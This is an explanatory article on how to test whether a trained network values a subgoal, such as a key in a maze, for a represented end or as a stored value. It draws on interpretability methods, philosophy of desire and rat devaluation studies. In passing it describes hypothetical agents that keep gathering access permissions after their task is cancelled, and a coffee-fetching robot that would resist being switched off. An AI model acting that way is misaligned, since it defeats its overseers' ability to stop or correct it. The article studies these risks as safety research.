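# Testing whether a neural network computes a subgoal's value from a represented end

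## Means, ends and values inside a trained network

An agent pursues some things as means and others as ends. Someone looking for their car keys so they can drive to work wants the keys as a means, and stops looking if they hear that the office is closed for the day. Philosophers call the value of a means instrumental and the value of an end terminal, or intrinsic.

The same distinction applies, less obviously, to artificial neural networks that learn to act, such as programs that play games, steer robots or carry out errands on a computer. These agents often pursue subgoals, which are intermediate states or objects, like a key that opens a door. Two agents that look exactly alike from outside can pursue the key for different reasons. One may compute, while acting, that the key leads to something further that it favours. The other may have learned in training to place a high value on keys,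 so that it pursues them whether or not anything lies behind the door.

One proposal is to look inside the network to determine whether a subgoal has instrumental or terminal value. Roughly, the value is instrumental if the network computes it, as it acts, from an internal representation of a further end, and terminal if the network encodes it directly, without needing such a representation. No single paper sets out the whole criterion. Its parts come from research on planning, animal learning and interpretability (the study of the inner workings of neural networks), and from philosophical work on desire.

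### A decision system with labelled parts

People distinguish means from ends without effort in ordinary planning. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) gives the example of a person who wants chocolate. The supermarket has chocolate, the car goes to the supermarket, and the keys open the car, so the person pockets the keys. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket, the person takes the keys out again, without having to learn separately to stop wanting them.

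The distinction is harder to put into words. English uses "want" both for saving a sister's life and for giving her penicillin. Defining terminal values as the ones that don't depend on further consequences seems wrong, because a person could value his sister's life terminally and still withhold the penicillin if her survival would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth.

Yudkowsky gets round this by dropping English and describing an ideal decision system with four parts:

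- a list of possible outcomes (the sister lives, the sister dies);
- a list of possible actions (give penicillin, withhold it);
- a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome (1 if she lives, 0 if she dies);
- a conditional probability function, which gives the chance of each outcome under each action.

The system scores an action A by its expected utility, which is the utility of every outcome O, weighted by how likely that outcome is given the action:

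EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

The sister lives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she doesn't. With a utility of 1 for her living and 0 for her dying, giving penicillin scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 and withholding it scores 0.3, so the system gives it. The black hole is no longer a problem, because "the sister recovers and then the Earth disappears" is a separate outcome with its own utility.

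Utility here belongs to outcomes, and expected utility belongs to actions. Both are numbers, but a programmer could make them separate types so that the computer rejects any attempt to use one as the other. Yudkowsky applies this distinction to a familiar argument about selfishness. A mother dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, and a philosopher insists that she acted for the feeling of importance she attached to the decision. She wanted her son to live, but the philosopher treats a feeling attached to her action as the outcome she wanted.

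Actions in this system lead directly to outcomes, with no intermediate steps that could have instrumental value, so penicillin has no value of its own. Instrumental value reappears only when the system has to represent how events cause other events. Suppose some state B tends to lead to C however B comes about. A planner whose goal is C can then save computation by first finding a B that leads to C, and then an action that leads to B. On this account, instrumental value is "purely an aid to the efficient computation of plans".

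A planner can save a subgoal's value and reuse it to avoid repeating work, but this shortcut can fail. Getting into the car is normally a good step towards the supermarket, but nobody would rip the door off with a steam shovel to do it. In that case, Yudkowsky says, the planner has to "toss away the cached value" and compute the expected utility afresh. Much of what follows depends on whether a trained network can do this, and whether it does.

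Instrumental values change with beliefs about facts. If a planner becomes convinced that penicillin causes pneumonia, it will value penicillin less, even though its utility function has not changed. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* describes the difference between terminal and instrumental value using a web of causes and effects. Terminal value can usually be assessed at a single event in the web, whereas instrumental value depends on what the agent expects to happen later. Adding up all the instrumental values in a plan therefore gives no meaningful total. In a plan to fetch the keys and drive the car to buy chocolate, the keys, the car and the drive all get their value from the same chocolate, so the sum would count it several times.

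Yudkowsky concedes that the system is far too inefficient to run in the real world and that human minds do not keep the two kinds of value apart. People cannot print out the network of their own values, so they have to rely on "error-prone projects of cognitive archaeology". Researchers can print out every number in an artificial network, but interpreting those numbers is harder.

### What training leaves behind

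A neural network has no parts labeled as Yudkowsky's four, and it may not have those parts at all. It is a long chain of arithmetic. The *weights* are numbers that encode whatever the network has learned. During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts them so that the outputs score better. The *activations* are the numbers the network produces on its way from a particular input to an output. At *runtime*, after training, the network processes inputs and acts with its weights fixed. News at runtime that the gem behind the door is now worthless can reach the network only through the input, so it can change only the activations.

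Developers do not write a utility function into a network's weights. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process, but the network's capabilities are learned, and in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms behind them. Looking at single neurons or attention heads (the components that carry information from one part of a text to another) gives little help, because each responds to several kinds of thing.

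A network may also solve a problem differently from a person. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition, the kind used to add hours on a clock. The network had learned a method built on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, whereas a person would add and carry. Researchers understood this only in retrospect. A network might represent an end in an equally unfamiliar form.

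Many of the agents at issue learn by reinforcement learning. The training process hands out a number, the *reward*, after each action, and adjusts the weights so that total reward grows. Reward scores what has just happened. *Value* is a forecast of reward still to come, and a *value function* assigns such a forecast to each situation s:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

E stands for the expected, or average, amount, r₁ is the reward after the next action, r₂ is the reward after the second, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For example, a maze might contain a key, a locked door and a gem behind the door, with a reward of 10 for the gem and none for anything else. If γ is 0.9 and the gem is three actions away once the agent has the key, picking up the key gives a reward of 0, but holding it has a value of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1.

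The agent's end is not necessarily the gem, even though the gem was the source of reward. Reward shapes the network during training, and there may be no reward signal at runtime. The network need not represent the gem's worth, because it only has to produce actions that led to reward in training.

An agent can arrive at the figure of 8.1 in two ways. It can look the number up, because training over many runs has tied the sight of a key to a high value, which the network reads out. Or it can plan, using a model of the world (internal information about what leads to what) to work out that the key opens the door, the door leads to the gem, the gem is worth 10, and 10 discounted twice is 8.1.

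Researchers call the first method model-free and the second model-based. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (2016) describes the trade-off between them. Model-free lookup takes little computation, but when the world changes, the agent cannot revise its behaviour until it has experienced the consequences. Model-based planning requires a computationally intensive search but lets the agent adapt quickly.

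The two agents behave identically as long as the maze stays as it was in training. Their behavior differs if the gem becomes worthless and both agents receive that information without any new experience with keys. The planner then computes a value of 0 for the key and walks past it, while the other agent still reads out 8.1 and picks the key up.

Mixtures of computed and stored values are common. A chess program typically searches some moves ahead and then applies a stored estimate to the positions it reaches, so it partly computes and partly looks up the value of winning a pawn.

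Training would never have produced the stored 8.1 without the gem's reward, so in Yudkowsky's terms it is a cached instrumental value. The criterion, however, concerns only runtime, when the stored 8.1 depends on no represented end, so under the criterion it counts as terminal. This does not imply that the network treats keys as its purpose or that anyone ever intended keys as a goal.

### Two ways of looking inside

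Researchers rely mainly on two tools. One is the *probe*, a small classifier that they train to read one piece of information from a network's activations, such as whether the gem in the current maze is worth anything. If the probe succeeds on runs it wasn't trained on, the activations carry that information, but the network may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes detect correlations rather than causes.

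*Activation patching* tests whether particular activations causally affect a network's behaviour. Researchers replace some activations in one run with those from another and observe what changes. If patching activations from a run with a worthless gem into a run with a valuable one makes the agent ignore the key, those activations can affect how strongly the agent favours the key. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability methods, describes patching as a way to find which activations matter. One example it gives is Marks and Tegmark's use of patching to locate where the language model LLaMA-2 represents truth. The review also reports that researchers have questioned how faithful the resulting explanations are.

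### Why it matters which kind of value an agent has

If a network computes a subgoal's value from an end, that value should disappear when the end does, whereas a value stored during training may persist. For example, an agent moving a company's files to a new server might gather access permissions as it goes, and the company might then cancel the move. If the agent was computing the value of permissions from the task, it should stop gathering them, provided it registers the cancellation and the permissions serve no other end it still has. If training left it with a stored value on permissions, it keeps gathering them even though the reason for doing so is gone. This is one of the ways that treating a means as an end does harm.

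Instrumental goals may also be less destructive than terminal goals while they are being pursued. *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the example of someone who cares only about baking one chocolate cake. This baker doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But the cupboard has no cocoa powder, so the baker sets out to get some. Melting the oven or smashing the eggs on the way to the shop would be a problem, because the cake still needs them. The baker must therefore get the cocoa without making the other steps of the plan much harder, an implicit limit that the goal of baking the cake does not have.

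There are more limits when the cake is itself a means. A chef whose only end is a restaurant's long-term success doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so the chef avoids wasting any ingredient or breaking any tool that a future dish might require. Other chefs work there too, so leftover eggs have to go back where they will look for them, or someone has to tell them where the eggs are. The limits therefore also include being predictable and keeping others informed. Wentworth and Lorell think this covers much of what AI researchers call corrigibility, which is roughly an agent's readiness to let the people responsible for it correct it or shut it down.

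Clean plates, counter space and money help with almost any dish. A chef who works for the restaurant's sake has reason to keep them available to everyone, whereas the usual worry is that an agent will grab such resources, whatever it ultimately wants. They therefore suggest that one could perhaps build a mind that has only instrumental goals and no terminal goal, and that keeps available the resources nearly every plan needs.

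Commenters on Wentworth and Lorell's post raised several objections to this. One was that the other chefs all want the restaurant to succeed, and Wentworth and Lorell themselves accept that a chef might happily wrong a taxi driver in another city. One commenter predicted that an agent without a terminal goal would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. The reply was that it would build these only in ways that left other plans intact, and would make them easy for others to use. The commenter granted that this cleared up a misunderstanding, but still thought that constraints are usually either brittle or crippling, and that a corrigible agent avoids paralysis because it has someone to ask. The reply to a related doubt was that constraints were mainly an illustration and that hard ones need not appear. I can find no good answer in the exchange to another objection, that in policing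 and war every subgoal has to withstand an opponent and consideration for other people's plans is abandoned first.

The closest thing to one was a commenter's remark that AI safety research faces far fewer opponents than policing does. That remark narrows the claim more than it defends it.

A distinction from the same discussion helps explain why the cocoa argument is much more secure than the proposal to drop terminal goals. An agent can protect its end by checking each action forward, asking whether smashing the eggs would spoil the cake. Or it can follow general limits, such as keeping changes small and reversible, without thinking about the cake. Only forward checking requires a represented end at runtime, since training could store general limits in the weights. An agent with no end to consult would have to rely on these stored limits. Under the criterion, its subgoals would then have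 terminal value, however considerate its behaviour. The post reports no experiments, so whether training can produce such an agent remains open.

Developers want some values to have the persistence that makes stored values worrying in other cases. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to think and act, explains why Claude should not undermine legitimate human oversight. But Anthropic does not want Claude's safety to depend on accepting this explanation, so it asks Claude to place "terminal value on broad safety". If the value of oversight were only the conclusion of an argument, a counterargument or a flaw in the model's other values could remove it. Anthropic also hopes that Claude will recognise how useful safety is for good outcomes. If training succeeded on both counts, and the terminal part took the form of a stored value, the value of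 oversight would be partly stored and partly computed. A model with only one of these parts could behave the same way in everyday use.

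## The criterion and what it requires

The maze with a key, a locked door and a gem is a better first example for stating the criterion exactly than a language model that values oversight. Every quantity in the maze has a definite size, but nobody can quantify how much a language model values oversight.

### Three networks that agree in training

Holding the key was worth 8.1 in that maze. Picking it up takes one more action, so just before the agent does so, the key's value is 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. Write g for what the gem is worth and p for the probability that the key opens the door. A planner then values the key at

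V = 0.9³ × g × p = 0.729·g·p

In training, g was always 10 and p was always 1. Suppose three networks learned in this maze. Network A does the planner's calculation each time it acts, using internal representations of g and p. Network B stores the number 7.29 and reads it out whenever a key is in view. Network C combines the two by computing 3 + 0.429·g·p, where the 3 is stored and the rest depends on the gem and the door.

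All three arrive at 7.29 in training. They differ once the agent receives news of a change without any new experience of keys:

| Situation | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training (g = 10, p = 1) | 7.29 | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| Worthless gem (g = 0, p = 1) | 0 | 7.29 | 3 |
| Gem worth twice as much (g = 20, p = 1) | 14.58 | 7.29 | 11.58 |
| Key works half the time (g = 10, p = 0.5) | 3.645 | 7.29 | 5.145 |

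### Four conditions

Three terms are needed to state the criterion. The *value signal* is the internal quantity or output that measures how strongly the network favours the subgoal. The *end representation* is the internal activity that carries what the end is and how much it is worth. The *link* is the network's internal information that the subgoal leads to the end. A subgoal's value is instrumental if it meets four conditions:

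1. End: when the end representation changes, the subgoal's value signal changes.
2. Link: when the link changes, the value signal changes.
3. Size: both changes go in the direction, and have roughly the size, that planning would predict.
4. Path: the effect runs through the end representation, and not through an input that affects the end representation and the value signal separately.

Network B fails the end condition, since its value for the key is 7.29 whatever the gem is worth.

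The link condition is needed because a network might assign a higher value to every object in the maze whenever the gem is valuable, without using any information about doors. The link the network represents may be false. If someone changes the lock and the agent has no way of knowing, network A still computes a value of 7.29 for the useless key, and that value is still instrumental.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) builds a similar idea into causal graphs of agents and their surroundings. Some arrows in these graphs are labeled "terminal" to mark the variables an agent cares about for their own sake rather than for their effects. The paper also defines an intervention that stops a variable from depending on its causes. In the maze, the door would then open or stay shut regardless of the key. An agent that knew this and still went after keys would care about the keys themselves, unless they were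 useful for something else.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), a rational person's instrumental desire gets stronger as the desire for the end gets stronger and as the means appears more useful. In the maze these two factors multiply, so for the size condition, planning predicts that doubling g should double the key's value, halving p should halve it, and changing g should make no difference when p is 0. The last prediction is the most demanding, because a network that added a bonus for valuable gems to a bonus for working keys would respond to changes in both g and p but still assign value to a useless key.

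The condition includes the word "roughly" because a network may have learned a discount other than 0.9, and its value signal may be in arbitrary units, so comparing ratios is safer than comparing raw amounts. Network C meets the size condition only in part. When the gem's worth doubles, C's value rises by a factor of about 1.59 instead of 2, although the part that depends on the gem does double, from 4.29 to 8.58.

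*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) applies a comparable standard to a model that predicts where other agents are going. The model has separate channels for an agent's desires and beliefs. The paper argues that accurate predictions are not enough to establish that the channels play these roles, and that editing a channel must also change the predicted goals coherently and selectively. In one check, which resembles the size condition, a simulator puts the agent into the same edited state of mind and computes which goal it would pursue, and the researchers compare this with the model's prediction. These desires belong to the agents whose movements the model predicts, so even a perfect result would not show that the model has ends of its own.

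The path condition rules out cases where the end representation and the value signal change together but the first has no effect on the second. Suppose a red lamp lights up whenever the gem is worthless. A network might use the lamp to set its end representation to zero. By a separate route, it might also lower the key's value when the lamp is on, because red lamps went with wasted trips in training. The end representation and the value signal would then fall together, by the same amount as in a network that plans.

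Let V(x, e) be the key's value signal, where x is the lamp and e is the end representation, with everything else unchanged. In the lamp-driven network, changing x changes V even when e is fixed. In network A, x affects V only through e, and changing e changes V even when x is fixed. Researchers cannot tell the two networks apart by only switching on the lamp. If they instead alter e directly and leave the lamp alone, they test the end and path conditions almost at once.

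### How much of the value is computed

Network C shows that the answer can be a matter of degree. A simple measure, though not a standard one, is the *computed share*, the fraction of a subgoal's value that disappears when the end representation is set to worthless. If V is the usual value and V₀ is the value with a worthless end, then

computed share = (V − V₀) / V

For network A this is (7.29 − 0) / 7.29 = 1. For network B it is (7.29 − 7.29) / 7.29 = 0. For network C it is (7.29 − 3) / 7.29 = 4.29 / 7.29, or about 0.59.

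The share depends on the starting point. If the gem is worth 20, C's share is 8.58 / 11.58, about 0.74, because the stored 3 is a smaller part of the total. If the key works only half the time and the gem is worth 10, the share is 2.145 / 5.145, about 0.42. The network is the same in each case, so a computed share is hard to interpret without the values of g and p.

The share also depends on where the signal's zero is. Suppose researchers read network A's value for the key from a signal that adds 5 to every value. They would see 12.29 with the usual gem and 5 with a worthless one, and get a share of 7.29 / 12.29, again about 0.59, so they would mistake A for C. One remedy is to read the same signal for an object the agent has no use for, such as a pebble, and subtract that reading from the others before computing the share.

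A third difficulty is that a subgoal may serve several ends. Perhaps the key also opens a cupboard with a coin in it, and C's remaining 3 is what the network computes for the coin. That 3 would remain after the gem was made worthless, just as a stored value would. A low share therefore means only that the value does not come from *this* end. Researchers have to repeat the test with any other ends they can think of before calling the remainder stored.

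### A definition that stays outside the network

A rival approach defines what an agent is acting for in terms of its choices. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) say that an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if the money were coming anyway. He would still want to start it if the car were going to burn anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

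The definition also counts means as intended. A robot sent to fetch coffee intends to acquire the beans, operate the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished, because it could skip any of these steps that was sure to happen anyway. By the same reasoning, network A and network B both intend to have the key, since either would equally accept an action that was guaranteed to get it the key some other way. The definition therefore distinguishes what an agent is after from side effects, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that wants the key to get the gem from one that just wants the key.

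Ward and colleagues also give a subjective version of their definition, which uses the agent's own beliefs and utility. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent is robustly optimal, which roughly means that it keeps choosing well when its environment changes and only changes its behaviour to gain utility. B is not robustly optimal if its utility is supposed to come from the gem, because it keeps collecting keys after the gem has become worthless, even when it could do something better.

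Ward and colleagues' treatment of multiple reasons is more directly useful here. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get the tax deduction. None of these reasons alone would be enough to make her give. Ward and colleagues count all three outcomes as intended, but not the charity newsletter she also receives.

Network C can be in Alice's position. Suppose picking up the key takes effort that subtracts 5 from the value of doing so. The stored 3 and the computed 4.29 together outweigh that effort, but neither does alone. If the gem becomes worthless, C leaves the key, as A does, and the key's value to C looks entirely instrumental from outside. If the effort subtracts only 2, C still picks up the key when the gem is worthless, as B does, and the key's value looks entirely terminal. Nothing inside C has changed between the two cases, which is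 a good reason to measure the value signal as well as the choice.

### Desires that come from other desires

Philosophers have mostly discussed the same distinction in connection with altruism, in debates over whether anybody ever wants another person's welfare for its own sake. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, John Doris, Stephen Stich and colleagues start by describing practical reasoning as a causal process in which a desire and a belief together cause or maintain another desire. Someone who wants an espresso and believes the best place to get one is the bar on Main Street comes to want to go to Main Street. Desires "produced or sustained" in this way are instrumental, and the rest are ultimate.

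The first three conditions closely match this account. The desire for espresso corresponds to the end representation, and the belief about Main Street corresponds to the link. The account also explains why some desires must be ultimate, because if every desire came from another, the chain would be circular or endless. This is a difficulty for the suggestion that one could build a mind with only instrumental goals, at least if "instrumental" has its usual philosophical meaning. The criterion applies to one pair of end and subgoal at a time, so we can use it without identifying the ultimate desire. For example, the open door can be both the end for which the agent wants the key and a subgoal on the way to the gem.

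The philosophical definitions differ from the criterion in mixed cases. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson's *Unto Others* (1998), as quoted by Brunero (2002) in *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations*, defines wanting something *solely* as a means as wanting it only because one believes that getting it will promote something else one wants. Any desire that does not depend solely on other desires in this way is ultimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire draws the line in the same place. In its example, a father wants his child to do well both for the child's sake and because he would lose sleep otherwise, so his desire is both intrinsic and instrumental.

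By these definitions, network C has an ultimate desire for the key, and so does a network that computes 99 per cent of the key's value from the gem and stores the other 1 per cent. That classification may be right for a debate about egoism, where even a little genuine concern for others would refute the claim that there is none. It is less useful for predicting how an agent will act when its task is cancelled, because the computed 99 per cent will nearly always matter more. The computed share measures how much of the key's value comes from the gem, which the yes-or-no definition leaves out.

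The four conditions also awkwardly classify what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls realizer desires. Suppose I want to be civil, and so want to refrain from yelling at a drunk outside my window. Refraining is itself a way of being civil, not something that leads to civility later. A network whose end was to own as many metal objects as possible might assign value to a key in the same way. The key's value would depend on the represented end and on the information that keys are metal, so it could meet all four conditions even though owning the key is part of the end and not a means to it. Either "leads to" in the link condition has to exclude such cases, or "instrumental" has to include them. The choice doesn't affect predictions about what happens when the end disappears.

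Brunero adds a distinction that supports including a link condition. Alice wants her father to be healthy because she believes this will make her mother happy. Barry wants his father to be healthy, and having that desire happens to give him a warm feeling. Something good follows in both cases, but only Alice is guided by a belief about what her father's health would cause. Brunero concludes that we can't infer anything about Barry's motives from the warm feeling, and that it is a mistake to treat him like an addict who helps people because helping is the only way to get heroin. Sober and Wilson disagree, and see the pleasure of helping as a reward like any other.

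For networks, Brunero's side of this dispute seems more useful. Network B's value for keys is causally related to gems, because gems produced the reward that created it, but B is not guided by any information about that relation. If such a causal connection were enough to make a value instrumental, almost everything a network learned from reward would qualify, and the word would no longer mark a useful distinction.

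Experiments on altruism have had to deal with the difference between an act leading to a result and a person believing that it does. The psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues tested the idea that people who feel empathy help to avoid disapproval. According to the altruism entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, participants read notes from a lonely student, Janet, and were then unexpectedly given a chance to befriend her. The experimenters told some participants to imagine how Janet felt and others to read objectively. They also led some to believe that nobody would ever know if they refused. If participants helped to avoid disapproval, secrecy should have removed their reason to help. Those who had imagined Janet's feelings offered more help than those who had read objectively, whether or not their choice was secret.

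This is the human counterpart of setting p to 0, and the result counts against one egoistic explanation. Doris, Stich and colleagues point out that it does not rule out another. Someone who believes that an all-knowing God punishes the unhelpful would expect God to know about a refusal even if it were in a sealed envelope. The experimenters had removed the link between refusing and being found out, but participants may still have believed in it. The only way to check this in people is to design another experiment, whereas researchers can in principle look for the link inside a network and change it directly.

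### Where a value came from and what it depends on now

The phrase "produced or sustained" covers two conditions, and a desire can meet one without the other. A person might start going to the bar on Main Street for the espresso, give up coffee, and find that they still want to go. Reasoning about espresso produced the desire but no longer sustains it. Taken literally, the definition still classifies the desire as instrumental. The criterion keeps only "sustained", so it would classify the desire as terminal.

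Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argued that adult motives are normally like this. A sailor may come to love the sea while earning a living on it. Later, as a wealthy banker, he no longer needs the sea but misses it more than ever. The bond with the original motive has become "historical, not functional". Allport was arguing against psychologists who traced every adult interest back to a handful of instincts. Some of his evidence came from animals. Rats that had learned a long, difficult path to a goal kept using it for a time after they had learned a short one. Rats with an irritant on their ears developed a habit of cleaning them, and were still cleaning them a month after the experiment began, when no trace of irritation remained.

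If a value's origin determines whether it is instrumental, then the key's value is instrumental in all three networks, assuming that the gem's reward produced C's stored 3. Even B's 7.29 is then a cached instrumental value. But this reading does not distinguish between networks that do entirely different things when the gem is worthless.

We also can't infer the mechanism from the training. Brunero makes a similar point about evolution. Suppose one parent ultimately wants their children to do well, and another has the same desire only because having it feels good. If both care for their children equally well, natural selection can't favour either, since it acts only on what they do. Training that scores a network's actions has the same limitation, so it does not favour A over B when g is always 10. Brunero notes that if the parents behaved differently enough for selection to matter, psychologists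 could presumably observe the difference too. The same is true of the maze. If some of the training gems had been visibly worthless and wasted trips had reduced the reward, B would have done worse than A.

Another reading appeals to what an agent would want on reflection. Arbital includes an early version of this reading, along with a definition that fits the criterion much better, on which a terminal preference is "derived locally", without looking at further consequences. Someone enjoying chocolate, for example, is not working out what eating it will lead to. A local evaluation can still cover a long period. If the good thing is spread over time, the agent evaluates the history up to some point, and nothing that happens afterwards changes the result. So a network's end could be a whole completed journey, provided that the network does not value the journey for what comes next.

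But the chocolate example requires that the person "otherwise approve" of the enjoyment. Arbital also says that, at the moral level, people justify terminal values without appealing to consequences. Approval and justification are separate from how the agent derives the preference, though philosophers do use them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, Richard Brandt held that the desires whose satisfaction makes a person better off are the ones that would survive "cognitive psychotherapy".

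It is unclear what this would mean for network B, because its weights are fixed and, as described, it has no machinery for comparing the stored 7.29 with the worth of the gem. One could add such machinery, or train the network further, and then see whether the value survived, but the outcome would depend heavily on what one added. Justifications are easier to get from systems that use language, but a system can give a good justification for a value it reached in some other way.

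Present dependence is what matters when a task ends or an end loses its worth. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows with a simple example that treating instrumental goals as terminal can lead an agent to highly undesirable outcomes, and that harm comes from what the agent pursues now, whatever its history. Researchers can also test for present dependence in a finished network without records of its training, which is useful because a network's weights do not include a log of what produced them. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* observes that people, too, probably do not store the whole history of how their values arose.

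The most obvious drawback of this choice is that "terminal" now covers mere habits. The altruism entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a proposal by Gęsiarz and Crockett (2015) that some helping comes from a habitual system, which repeats what past experience has made valuable, even when the reward is no longer available. Such behaviour may involve no ultimate desire. Network B is much more like this than like a person who loves keys, but the criterion still counts its value for keys as terminal.

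Ignoring origin also discards information that a developer would want. If B's value came from training in which every key led to a gem, that history suggests what to change to remove the value, which a developer couldn't tell just from knowing that it is stored. Piccinini and Schulz (2019), as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, offer a sensible precedent from the altruism debate. They classify desires both by what they are for and by what produced them, so a desire for someone else's welfare that a person learned through reward still counts as altruistic, though only "non-classically". Researchers could likewise report a computed share and, where they know it, say separately what produced the stored part.

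Finally, the verdict can change during a single run. A network with a memory might work out the key's value from the gem when it enters the maze, then remember the answer. If researchers make the end representation worthless at the entrance, the key's value disappears and the computed share is 1. If they wait until the network has stored the answer, the value stays at 7.29 and the share is 0. The network has the same weights in both tests, so researchers who report a computed share have to say when they changed the end.

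## Testing from behaviour by devaluing the end or cutting the link

Psychologists studying rats developed the oldest tests of this kind. They could not directly edit a rat's representation of the food's value, so they changed how much the rat valued the food and watched what it did next. The same designs work on artificial agents, with some of the same weaknesses.

### Making the end worthless

A devaluation experiment has three stages:

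1. The rat learns to do something that gets it food, such as pressing a lever.
2. With the lever out of reach, the experimenter makes the food worthless to the rat, often by making it ill after it eats.
3. The lever comes back, and the experimenter counts presses without delivering any food.

The lever has to be absent in the second stage and the food in the third, because otherwise the rat could learn something new about pressing. If pressing still produced the food that now disgusts the rat, a stored value for the lever, like network B's for the key, would soon fall. After a few minutes, experimenters couldn't tell the rat from one that had worked out the consequences in advance. Rats that get nothing for pressing gradually stop anyway, so experimenters compare two groups instead of looking for a decline in one.

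An artificial agent with fixed weights needs the same precautions if it has a memory, because it can store what happens during a run and act on it a few steps later.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them a second type regardless of what they did. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the food it had pressed for, and a control group an aversion to the free food. When the rats could press the lever again but received no food, the first group pressed less than the control group. A general loss of appetite does not explain the difference, because both groups had acquired an aversion. Later retraining confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. A second experiment, which alternated the two foods within each session instead of giving them on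 separate days, had the same result.

So the value of pressing depended at least partly on the value of the food, but the experiment does not show how much of it did. If a rat presses half as often, the value it puts on pressing has not necessarily halved, because nobody knows how its rate of pressing depends on that value.

*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a stricter version with two levers, each delivering a different flavour of pellet. The experimenter devalues one flavour and lets the rat choose between the levers. A rat that feels unwell or has lost interest in the task presses both levers less, but to avoid only the lever for the devalued flavour, a rat needs information about which lever led to which flavour.

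The result can also change over an animal's life. Akam and colleagues summarise research in which learned actions are at first sensitive to devaluation but can become insensitive after extensive training under the right conditions. Under the criterion, the value of pressing the lever then changes from instrumental to terminal, even though the lever has led to the same food throughout. A devaluation test on a partly trained agent may therefore poorly predict the result for the fully trained one.

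### When the rat has not heard the news

A rat that keeps pressing a lever after its food is devalued may have a stored value for the lever, or it may not have registered that the food is now worth less. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press for pellets and then made them less hungry. The reduction in hunger had no detectable effect on pressing unless the rats had previously eaten the pellets while not hungry. Without that experience, the rats seem not to have known that pellets are worth less on a full stomach. The experimenters had changed the end, but the rats' representation of it still had the old value, so the continued pressing was not evidence of a stored value for the lever.

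Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, found the same problem in a task much like the maze with a key and a door. Thirsty rats had to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse, to get a sugar solution. Eight rats received an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, immediately after a single session with sugar. Another eight received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar. The next day both groups had access to the lever and the chain, without sugar. The rats injected immediately performed the last action in the sequence less than the other group did, but performed the first action just as much.

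A second experiment shows that the first action had instrumental value, like the last, although this result alone would suggest that it had terminal value. This time all the rats fell ill straight away, and half of them then tasted the sugar again with the lever and chain removed. Those rats did less of the first action as well. They had learned nothing new about the action itself, so its value must have depended on a representation of the sugar that the illness alone had not updated.

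It is less clear why the last action responded at once. Balleine and colleagues suggest that the sight of the last lever or chain, which the rats had seen just before each taste of sugar, adds motivation that illness removes directly, while the first action depends on what the sugar was like when the rat last tasted it. They also discuss the possibility that the first action is tied to less striking features of the sugar, which become unpleasant only when the rat meets them again alongside the striking ones. Either way, anyone who devalues the end and sees no change in a distant subgoal has to check that the animal or network has registered the devaluation. In an artificial network, a probe can help check this.

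### Breaking the link

The matching test keeps the end's value the same and cuts the link between the end and the subgoal. In the maze, the agent might see that someone has changed the lock while the gem behind the door is still worth 10. If the agent registers this, each of networks A, B and C assigns the key the same value as it does when the gem is worthless.

That might suggest that one of the two tests is redundant. It is not, because of a further kind of network. Suppose network D learned in training that a key in view means 0.729 of a gem to come, after discounting. It stores that forecast and multiplies it by the gem's current worth:

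V = 0.729 × g

D uses the same formula as network A, except that its stored number already includes p. It passes every devaluation test, but it still computes 7.29 when someone changes the lock. Researchers in reinforcement learning call a stored forecast of which situations will follow a successor representation. It is a sensible compromise because it lets the agent respond to changes in what things are worth without searching through the maze.

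D meets the end condition but fails the link condition, so the criterion does not count its value for the key as instrumental. This is somewhat harsh, since that value vanishes when the end does. But devaluing the end and cutting the link correspond to different practical risks. D stops collecting keys if its task is cancelled, but it keeps collecting them if the task continues and keys are no longer useful for it.

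A link test needs controls as much as devaluation does. An agent might neglect the key after its door's lock is changed merely because something in the maze looks odd. Changing the lock on a different door, one that this key never opened, controls for this, just as giving the control rats an aversion to the free food does in the devaluation test. The key-and-door tests on a language model described later in this reference use the same pair of changes.

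### The order in which an animal learns

Experimenters can also build a value in stages and choose whether there is any value to store at each stage. Two classic designs use signals A and B and food, but in different orders.

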